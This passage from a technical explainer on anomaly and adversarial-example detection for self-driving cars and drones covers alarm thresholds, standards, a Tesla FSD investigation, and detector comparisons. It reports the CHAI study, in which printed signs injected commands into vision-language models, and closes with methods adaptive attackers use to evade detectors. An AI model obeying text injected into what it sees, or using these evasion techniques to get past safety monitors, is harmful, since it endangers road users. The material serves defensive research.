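Engineers run the detector on normal recordings that were not used in training. For a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, they choose the threshold that 99% of the frames score below. With 50,000 frames, 500 score above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of anomalies that score above the threshold, and engineers can measure it only for the anomalies in their test set.

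The held-out recordings should come from different drives than the training recordings. Neighbouring frames are near copies, so a random split would put nearly identical frames in both sets. The held-out scores would then be too low, and so would the threshold set from them.

An FPR of 1% is also an average over conditions. Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of normal frames in dry daylight and 5.5% on rainy nights, and rainy nights make up a tenth of the recordings. The average is 1%, but the rate on rainy nights is more than five times that. A higher threshold for rain would lower that rate, but the detector would also miss more real faults in the rain.

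### False alarms per hour

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one. One false alarm per 100 hours would require an FPR of about one in 10.8 million, which is too low to measure with a test on a few thousand images. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate and none occur in *n* hours, the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below one per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm.

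A detector needs a lower false alarm rate when dangerous anomalies are rare. If a dangerous anomaly occurs once in 1,000 hours and the detector raises one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A driver who has seen several hundred false alarms will probably ignore the real one.

### Voting over several frames

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only if the detector has flagged at least three of the last five frames. If every normal frame has a 1% chance of a flag, independent of the others, the probability for a group of five is

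$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.01^3\cdot 0.99^2+\binom{5}{4}\,0.01^4\cdot 0.99+0.01^5\approx 9.85\times 10^{-6}$$

Multiplied by 108,000 groups an hour, this gives about one false alarm an hour instead of 1,080.

Real frames are not independent, though, because whatever pushes one frame over the threshold, such as low sun on a wet road, usually does the same to the next. If the 1,080 flagged frames come in two-second bursts of 60 frames each, there are 18 bursts an hour, and every one passes the vote. Voting removes isolated flags, such as those from sensor noise, but does little about runs of flags on a confusing stretch of road. Engineers therefore have to count false alarms on continuous recordings instead of calculating them from the single-frame FPR.

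The car also keeps moving while the system waits. The third flag comes two to four frames after the first, or 67–133 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres per hour), the car travels 2–4 metres in that time, or 6–12 metres if the camera records only ten frames a second. This adds little to the 64 metres the car needs to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. But a vote long enough to outlast a two-second burst would add 60 metres, nearly doubling the stopping distance.

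If flags on attacked frames are independent, a majority vote over five frames improves detection only when the detector flags more than half of attacked frames. A detector that flags 80% of them triggers an alarm in 94% of five-frame groups, but one that flags 40% does so in only 32%.

### Combining detectors

A vehicle can also run several detectors on the same frame. Suppose there are three, each with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%, and their errors are independent.

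| Alarm rule | FPR | Normal frames flagged per hour | Attacked frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1,080 | 20% |
| Any of the three | 2.97% | 3,208 | 0.8% |
| At least two of the three | 0.03% | 32 | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 48.8% |

The two-of-three rule's advantage in both columns may be smaller in practice, because false alarms can coincide. Fog, for example, can blur the camera image, raise the novelty score and make the camera disagree with the LiDAR, all in the same second.

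A bigger problem with a majority vote is that the detectors look for different things. A gap in the LiDAR points may be the only sign of an erased pedestrian, and the vote would overrule the one detector that flagged it. For specialised detectors, it makes more sense to accept an alarm from any of them and tighten each threshold. Keeping the combined FPR at 1% limits each of the three detectors to about 0.33%, which lowers its TPR.

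### Which errors reach the brakes and the steering

Zhang and colleagues use a graph to show which errors reach the controls. The graph links each attack to the errors it causes in successive modules, and finally to a physical consequence, such as a collision or leaving the road. An error passes along a link only if it meets certain conditions.

| Link | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Through sensor fusion | The false measurement outweighs the other sensors |
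| Into tracking | The error lasts for several frames and changes over time |
| Into path prediction | The error is present in every frame and changes over time |
| Into planning | Often depends on the scene and on where the vehicle intends to go |
| To braking or a collision | The error is close to the vehicle, and the vehicle is moving |

The tracker should therefore filter out a phantom that appears for a single frame. One that appears in 70% of frames may get through, because the tracker bridges the gaps and passes on a continuous object. An attack that disturbs only two frames in every five never triggers the three-of-five vote, but a tracker that tolerates such gaps could still keep tracking the false object.

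Errors affect steering mainly through the estimated positions of the lane and the vehicle. If either estimate drifts sideways, the planner shifts the path and the controller steers along it, even if the system detects no false object.

Software could use these conditions to reduce unnecessary responses without changing any threshold. A suspicious score calls for braking if the object is in the planned path, but not if it is a parked car across the street. Ranking alarms this way fails for objects that an attacker has hidden, because there is no detected object whose distance the software could check. The graph also depends on expert judgement. Two specialists built each version separately and then settled their differences, and 15 other experts commented. Because the graph contains no probabilities, engineers can use it to help decide which alarms to handle first, but not to prove that any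 alarm is safe to ignore.

### Choosing a response

The right threshold depends on what the vehicle does next. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that the response would then prevent, and *K* the harm that it causes if the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)K, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{K}{H+K}$$

If slowing down gently prevents 500 times as much harm as it can cause, the vehicle should do it whenever *p* exceeds 0.2%. If an emergency stop on a motorway prevents only 20 times as much harm as it can cause, *p* has to exceed 4.8%. One detector can therefore use several thresholds, with milder responses at lower scores. But the detector's score first has to be converted into a probability, which requires an estimate of how common real anomalies are.

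**Discounting a sensor** is the mildest response, since the vehicle keeps driving on the others. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the weight of colour and depth images using several measures of uncertainty, because each measure reacts to different kinds of degradation. The system may discount the wrong sensor, since a disagreement between the camera and LiDAR does not by itself show which of them is wrong. Some sensors also have no substitute, such as the inertial sensors that drones need to stay stable. Zhang and colleagues give 400 times a second as a typical rate for a drone's innermost control loop.

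**Slowing down** gives every later check more time. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres a second reduces the braking distance from 64 to 29 metres. But sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in 2022 into Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly and closed it on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That finding concerns one group of vehicles and does not show that hard braking in dense traffic is safe.

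How hard a car should brake also depends on what is ahead. Ferreira and colleagues would have it stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for a moving vehicle. They think stopping for every object a laser senses would be too conservative, because the car would hardly be usable. But if the alarm concerns the object's label, the software lacks the reliable label it needs to choose between stopping and slowing down.

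**Handing over to a human** works only if the human is ready. A driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel travels 150 metres at motorway speed. One way to gain time is to decide in advance where the human should drive. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that used earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and drove autonomously only where the predicted performance was good enough. This method can't help with an unexpected patch of fog.

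**Stopping** a car in a motorway lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a hazard. To pull over first, the car needs working sensors to find a free space. A drone can't just stop, and landing on a street full of people may be more dangerous than flying on.

### Attackers who want the alarm

An attacker can exploit any response to an alarm by triggering it deliberately. This is easier than making a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because the input only has to look strange rather than produce a specific wrong output. An ordinary umbrella set off the drone-tracking check VOGUES, and pulsed light made a security camera switch on its night-time lamp.

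If every alarm stops the vehicle, an attacker can block a road by triggering the detector, without fooling the perception network. If an alarm makes the software discount the camera, an attacker could trigger one to disable the camera, then feed the LiDAR false points that no other sensor contradicts. Improving the detector's TPR makes both attacks easier, because a more sensitive detector is easier to set off.

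Graded responses limit the damage from false alarms. A car that slows down and checks another sensor loses some time, but one that brakes hard at the first alarm may cause a crash. An attacker could exploit a rule that ignores a detector after several false alarms in a row, by provoking false alarms until the software stops responding and then starting the real attack.

### Standards and law

The engineering standards divide bad inputs by cause. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as low sun shining into a camera. It excludes cyberattacks. Engineers following it look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk, and then test for conditions they had not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of safety work to AI components in road vehicles, including their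 training data and their monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard.

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cyberattacks, centers on a threat analysis that rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. The analysis uses feasibility instead of frequency because attacks, unlike fog, do not occur at random. An FPR or TPR measured on ordinary roads can therefore support a safety case under ISO 21448, but it is weak evidence of how a detector will perform under a deliberate attack.

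These standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. UN Regulation 155, however, is binding in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a certified cybersecurity management system and take measures to detect and prevent attacks on their vehicles, but the regulation sets no minimum true-positive rate or maximum false-alarm rate for a perception monitor.

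Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, which are covered by EU vehicle law, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

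Dividing responsibility between safety and security teams is awkward when an attacker deliberately triggers a stop. The security team is responsible for the attack and the safety team for any resulting collision, but both depend on the same alarm threshold. If the safety team lowers the threshold to catch more dirty lenses, the security team has to consider that an attacker can now stop the vehicle more easily.

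### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns this chain from degraded sensor to alarm to response. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise, and it relies on cameras alone to see the road. The first stage of the investigation began on 17 October 2024 and covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

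NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

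Tesla began work on an update to the software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Nine crashes are too few to estimate how often the system fails, and they leave out the times it warned a driver in time. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused some crashes to go unreported.

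NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and from there to the alert and to disengagement. These delays add up. If recognition takes one second, the alert another half second and the driver's reaction 2.5 seconds, a car at 30 metres a second travels 120 metres before it starts to brake. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the warning would come too late even though the detector had worked.

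In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the thresholds and the numbers of correct and false alarms. It wants to know which changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a real warning.

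Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, now covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and reported no outcome. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the detection software but has not concluded that either is defective.

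## How detectors for adversarial examples compare with anomaly detectors

Anomalies are unusual by definition, but adversarial examples need not be, because their definition requires only a limited, deliberate change to the input and a wrong output. One attack in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) changed the brightness values of CIFAR-10 images by only about 1.3 levels out of 255 (root mean square). The noise in a dark photograph can easily be larger. The attack succeeded on all 100 test images, and the classifier gave the wrong labels an average confidence of 97.9%.

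Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial examples as a covariate shift, like fog or a change of style, but place them closest to the training data. An input can also be unfamiliar and altered, for example if an attacker changes a picture of a deer to lower its novelty score.

### Average case and worst case

The two definitions call for different error rates. Let *s* be the detector score and *t* the threshold. For anomalies from a distribution *Q*, the true-positive rate (TPR) is an average:

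$$\text{TPR}_{\text{average}} = P_{x\sim Q}\,[\,s(x) > t\,]$$

Against an attacker, an image counts as protected only if the detector flags every altered version that fools the model:

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{worst}} = P_{x\sim P}\,[\,s(x') > t \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\,]$$

Suppose 1,000 altered versions of an image fool the model and the detector flags 999 of them. If the versions were drawn at random, the true positive rate would be 99.9%. An attacker who can test them will use the one the detector misses, so in the worst case this image is unprotected.

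The average detection rate on a test set is a fair estimate of how well a detector will catch anomalies such as mud and stray animals, but for adversarial examples it describes only the attacks in that test set. Unless stated otherwise, the detection rates below are averages over the test attacks, measured against oblivious attackers, who don't know about the detector.

### Errors under random noise

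There is a link between the two cases, though. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared a classifier's error rate on noisy images with the distance to its nearest adversarial example. They started with a linear model, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

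$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same noise moves the image by about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Noise spreads over 3,072 directions and very little of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attacker heads straight for it.

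Neural networks are not linear, but most of the results Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this formula. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error of this kind at a distance of 0.246, and projected gradient descent (PGD) found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong class needed a distance of only 0.024.

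Robustness to adversarial examples is linked to robustness to random noise, so engineers can use noise as a simple test of a defence. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had merely made the gradient useless to the attacker. None of them improved accuracy under random noise, so this test would have exposed them. But the link doesn't extend to every kind of degradation. Training on adversarial examples made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but its accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. It also did worse in simulated fog, so a vehicle that is hard to attack could be less reliable in bad weather.

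*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares ordinary errors with adversarial examples on an artificial image task where the correct boundary between the classes is known. Ordinary errors lay close to that boundary and were difficult for people too, but adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that produced another image natural to the task reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

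If most adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural images, a good enough measure of unusualness could flag them. The remaining 10% resemble ordinary hard cases, so a detector could reject them only by also rejecting many normal images.

### Confidence

The simplest novelty score, maximum softmax, flags inputs on which the network has low confidence. This works for some attacks. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that Xu and colleagues tested, the JSMA attack produced an average confidence of only 43.3% in the wrong label, while the average on normal images was 92.2%. Other attacks produced confidence above 97%, so a threshold that caught them would also reject most normal images.

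PGD is difficult for this detector because it keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. This happens even when the attacker does not know about the detector. Sensor faults and unfamiliar objects are not optimized to increase the loss, and they lower the network's confidence in some cases and leave it high in others.

### Feature distance

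*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score as a single method for detecting both unfamiliar and adversarial images. The researchers calculated the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum. Early layers often separated normal from abnormal images better than the last layer did. Before measuring the distance, they changed the image slightly in the direction that reduced it, which helped separate normal images from unfamiliar ones.

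With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the plain distance at the last layer flagged 54.5% of images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With these additions, the full method flagged 96.4%, compared with 32.5% for maximum softmax.

To choose the layer weights, Lee and colleagues needed examples of what the detector should find. In practice nobody has a sample of every unfamiliar object, so they also tried weights chosen on adversarial examples from FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. This is how many unfamiliar images the detector flagged on a ResNet classifier, again at an FPR of 5%:

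| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Weights chosen on the same unfamiliar data | Weights chosen on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The detector still did better than maximum softmax, which flagged about 20% in the CIFAR-100 tests. But the losses show that the best layers for detecting an attack are not necessarily the best for detecting new content. The method uses the same formula for both tasks, though each may need its own weights and threshold to get good results.

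The detector's performance also varied across attacks that were not used to choose its weights. With weights chosen on FGSM, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 for BIM, which repeats the FGSM step many times much as PGD does, but only 0.781 for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Choosing the weights on DeepFool images raised the AUROC for DeepFool to 0.916. DeepFool's small changes probably move the features only just into the wrong class, so there is less distance to measure.

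An older detector in the same comparison combined the density of the training features with the network's confidence, and it did far worse than chance on an attack it wasn't trained on. After training on FGSM, its AUROC for one of the networks was 0.860 on FGSM images but 0.031 on BIM images, which means it nearly always ranked an attacked BIM image as more normal than a real one. Testing only on FGSM would not have revealed this failure.

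### Reactions to small changes

Other detectors alter the input slightly and compare the network's outputs before and after. Feature squeezing, developed by Xu and colleagues, simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels. It flags the input if the network's outputs for the original and simplified images differ too much.

To reduce a brightness value *v* between 0 and 1 to *i* bits, the software calculates

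$$q_i(v) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}$$

Four bits leave 16 levels, which are 17 units apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack adds 8 units to two pixels:

| | Original | Attacked | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 100 | 108 | 102 | 102 |
| Pixel B | 110 | 118 | 102 | 119 |

Rounding removes the change to pixel A but more than doubles the change to pixel B. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, also warns that a badly designed squeezer can enlarge the perturbation. If brightness values are spread evenly, 8 out of 17 pixels jump by a whole level and the other 9 stay the same, so rounding breaks up the attack's precise pattern but leaves the average change at 8 units.

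The detector can then score the difference between the outputs by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If an attacked image gets 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and the simplified version gets 0.10 and 0.90, the score is 1.70. A normal image whose probabilities change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.93 and 0.07 scores 0.04.

Squeezing works better against some attacks than others. The next table shows how often the CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct label before and after two kinds of squeezing. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block.

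| Images | No squeezing | Four bits | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| FGSM (one large step) | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| BIM (many small steps) | 8% | 29% | 56% |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 2% | 72% | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner, small change to many pixels | 0% | 84% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner, large change to few pixels | 0% | 7% | 88% |

Rounding does little against large changes to a few pixels, because a pixel changed from black to white is still white after rounding. The median filter removes such pixels, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat on normal images. FGSM and BIM attacks work best against both methods. They change the image much more than is needed to fool the network, so the network is less likely to return to the correct label when rounding disturbs the pattern.

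Xu and colleagues therefore combined several squeezers into one detector. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attackers did not know about the detector. Each squeezer requires another run of the network, so a vehicle with two squeezers needs three runs per frame.

The log-odds test in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses random noise in place of rounding. For the predicted class *y* and another class *z*, it takes the difference of their logits, $f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$, and measures the average change when noise η is added:

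$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\,[\,f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)\,]$$

Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign, with logits of 8 for "speed limit" and 5 for "stop". The "stop" logit minus the "speed limit" logit is −3. If this difference averages −1 over many noisy copies, *g* is 2. If normal speed limit signs have an average *g* of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, this image is 4.25 standard deviations above normal and triggers an alarm. The test also suggests "stop" as the true label, because that class gained the most.

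According to *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), the test relies on the idea that an attack fits one exact image so closely that noise partly undoes it. In a purely linear model, random noise would have no effect on average, and *g* would be zero for every image. The test therefore works only if the network's response curves in a particular way around attacked images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that this is true of standard attacks but not of all adversarial examples.

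Both methods can also respond to unfamiliar objects, because the network's output for such objects is often unstable. The novelty score PRO is based on the same assumption. But a network that firmly classifies a deer as a car will probably still do so after rounding or a little added noise.

Sensor faults trigger these detectors only if they make the label unstable. The median filter removes a few hot pixels, and if the label stays the same, the detector raises no alarm even though the sensor is defective. This is useful for a monitor meant to catch wrong outputs, but a workshop looking for damaged cameras needs the checks on the raw signal.

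### Influential regions

An adversarial patch changes many neighbouring pixels by a large amount, so it is likely to survive rounding and mild noise. But its influence comes from a single region, which patch detectors try to find. One method covers each part of the image in turn and reruns the network each time. If hiding one small area changes the result completely, that area is suspicious.

But small real objects can also strongly affect the network's output. Covering a distant stop sign, for example, should make the label "stop sign" disappear. A better test is whether covering a region makes a new label or object appear. If covering a sticker on a stop sign changes the label from "speed limit" to "stop", the sticker was probably overriding the rest of the sign. Similarly, if the network detects a pedestrian only after a printed pattern on a jacket is covered, the pattern was probably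 hiding the wearer.

Covering each cell of an 8 × 8 grid in turn takes 64 extra runs of the network per image, or 640 a second at ten frames a second. Faster methods use the gradient to estimate which pixels matter most, or check whether a few positions in the network's feature map outweigh all the others. The covered area also has to be large enough, because a half-covered patch may still fool the network.

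A patch detector might also respond to mud on the lens if the mud causes the wrong label. It should not respond to the deer, because covering the deer removes the label "car", just as covering a real car would, and no other object appears in its place.

### The history of queries

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the gradient and has to find a working change by trial and error, which often means sending the model thousands of nearly identical images. A query-history detector stores a compact description of each recent image from the same user and raises an alarm when a new image is too similar to many of the earlier ones. It can therefore stop an attack before any altered image succeeds. Xu and colleagues consider this a major advantage for online services, because the operator can block the user after the failed attempts.

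Query-history detection suits a vehicle much less well. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical in normal driving, so a similarity alarm would go off constantly. An attacker would also search for an adversarial example elsewhere, on a copy of the model or a similar vehicle, and show the car only the finished result. Among anomalies with natural causes, the detector would flag a frozen camera, which a simpler check already catches, but would miss an unfamiliar object, which leaves no suspicious history.

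### Three kinds of input, two detectors

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested anomaly scores on unfamiliar images, ordinary adversarial examples and a third kind of input that reverses the usual attack. Instead of making a small change that alters the label, this attack makes a large change that preserves it:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_{\text{large}} \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

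The result can look like coloured noise to a person, while the network still classifies it as the original object with almost 100% confidence. It isn't an adversarial example under the definition used here, because the change is large and the label stays the same. But it is an anomaly, and a vehicle should not rely on a network that classifies coloured noise as a car.

Borji set each threshold to flag 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images. These are the shares that the detectors flagged on a ResNet-18 classifier:

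| Images | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (PGD) | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70% | 53% |
| Heavily distorted, label kept | 100% | 0% |

The energy score also flagged none of the distorted images. Both output scores were useful only for the natural anomalies, because the two attacks produce confident outputs. The feature distance, by contrast, detected the attacks more easily than the house numbers. A high detection rate on adversarial examples therefore does not guarantee that a detector recognises new objects, or vice versa.

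The evidence that people cannot recognise the distorted images is weak. Five people gave 260 usable answers. They recognised 85% of the undistorted images, which are hard to make out at 32 × 32 pixels, and 8% of the most strongly distorted ones, which was one correct answer out of 12. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised 48.5% of the strongly distorted images, but only about 15% when random noise of the same size replaced the attack. The attack therefore leaves traces of the object that another network can still use.

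The Mahalanobis result did not survive an adaptive attacker. Borji added the detector's distance to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y) + \lambda\, d_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x')$$

The loss term keeps the label, and λ sets how strongly the attack also pulls the features back towards the class average. With λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while every attack still succeeded with just as much distortion. The success rate was still 99% at λ = 0.02, but fell to 77% at 0.05 and 11% at 1. The attacker therefore has to avoid setting λ too high, though the usable range is wide.

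A second detector, which Borji had fitted to different images, missed the altered inputs just as completely. The attacker therefore doesn't need the detector's exact parameters, although this attack used full access to the classifier. A detector that measured the distance at an earlier layer caught 22% of the images when the attack accounted for only the last features, but none when it accounted for both layers. Training the classifier on ordinary adversarial examples did not prevent the evasion either.

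One detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, detected none of the adaptive attacks when its threshold came from images that were not used to compute those matrices. When the threshold came from the same images as the matrices, the detector flagged 100% of the adaptive images, but it also flagged 77% of new normal images.

The advantage of feature distance also depends on the network and on how distance is measured. On a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Mahalanobis distance flagged at most 50% of the distorted images even without an adaptive attack, and only 1% at the mildest distortion. This transformer had 1.8 million parameters and was less accurate than ResNet-18, so larger ones may behave differently. On ResNet-18, a nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the direction of the feature vectors flagged none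 of the distorted images. Results on ten ImageNet classes, with a much larger ResNet, matched the table above. Borji tested only digital changes and did not try to reproduce the distortions in front of a camera.

### Readable signs as commands

Some newer driving and drone systems use a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that an attacker can give such a system orders by placing a readable sign in view of its camera. The model reads the sign correctly and then treats it as an instruction.

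They tested this on drones choosing a landing site, drones tracking a police car, and DriveLM, a system that answers a series of questions about the road and then chooses an action. An attack succeeded if the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The attacker could query the model but had no access to its parameters. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs, and the last two come from tests with a small robotic vehicle and printed signs.

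| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because InternVL often gave the attacker's preferred output even when no sign was present. On DriveLM, the sign raised the rate of that output by only 18 percentage points for InternVL, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If they are right, later models that read better could be more vulnerable too, unless developers train them to ignore such signs. Both models are now old, and the study has no results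 for current ones.

In the robot test, another vehicle blocked the path and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o perceived the scene correctly, and its explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

Most detectors would have little to detect in a sign of this kind. Like an adversarial patch, it is physically present, so checks on the signal should not flag it. Text on posters and vans is common in street scenes, so the image may not be unusual. Rounding or mild noise leaves the words legible. A patch detector would find that the sign determines the outcome, but a real temporary "road closed" sign should do so too. Query monitoring could reveal the search for effective wording if the attacker used an online service, but InternVL's parameters are public, so an attacker can run it privately. Burbano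 and colleagues did not test any of these detectors.

They suggest filtering for text in the image or injected commands in the model's output, and training models to resist such signs. A filter that removed all text would also remove legitimate road signs. The software has to judge whether a sign has authority over the vehicle, which depends on who put it there and why, and none of the scores above measures that. As a safeguard, a separate rule later in the chain could forbid the vehicle to drive into an obstacle, whatever the model recommends.

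### Which detector responds to which cause

In the table below, the entries for unfamiliar objects, small digital changes and distorted images rest largely on the measurements above. Most of the other entries follow from how the detectors work, and none of these studies compared the detectors side by side on those inputs. All entries for attacks assume an oblivious attacker.

| Cause | Signal, physics and cross-sensor checks | Low confidence | Feature distance | Reaction to small changes | Influential region | Query history |
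|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the label is unstable | If one blotch changes the label | Frozen image only |
| Unfamiliar object | Rarely | Sometimes | Often, depending on tuning | Sometimes | No | No |
| Sensor attack | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Small digital change | No | Rarely | Often | Often | Rarely | During a black-box search |
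| Adversarial patch | If the object's movement does not fit its label | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | During a black-box search |
| Heavy distortion, label kept | No, if digital | No | Yes on ResNet, about half on a small transformer | Not tested | Not tested | During a black-box search |
| Readable sign with a command | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, but also for genuine signs | During a search on an online service |

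## How adaptive attackers evade detectors

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an input that makes the perception model give a wrong output and also keeps the detector score below the threshold. Fewer inputs meet both conditions than meet the first alone, but the detector fails if the attacker can find even one within the size limit.

### The adaptive objective

Let *s* be the detector score and *t* the threshold. The attacker looks for an input *x*′ with

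$$f(x') \ne y, \qquad s(x') \le t, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Gradient methods such as PGD need a single number to increase, so attackers usually combine the first two conditions in a weighted loss:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

If the weight λ on the detector score is too small, the detector flags the result, and if it is too large, the label never changes. Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis detector used this kind of weighted loss. An attacker can also alternate between two kinds of step, raising the classifier's loss while the label is still correct and lowering the detector score once it is wrong. This needs no λ, but one step can undo the last.

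Some detectors contain operations without a useful gradient. This makes inputs that pass the detector harder to find, but they still exist. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds brightness values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same and the gradient is zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the standard workaround, in which the attacker runs the real rounding step but calculates the gradient as if the pixel had passed through it unchanged. For detectors that add random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

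### An example with two features

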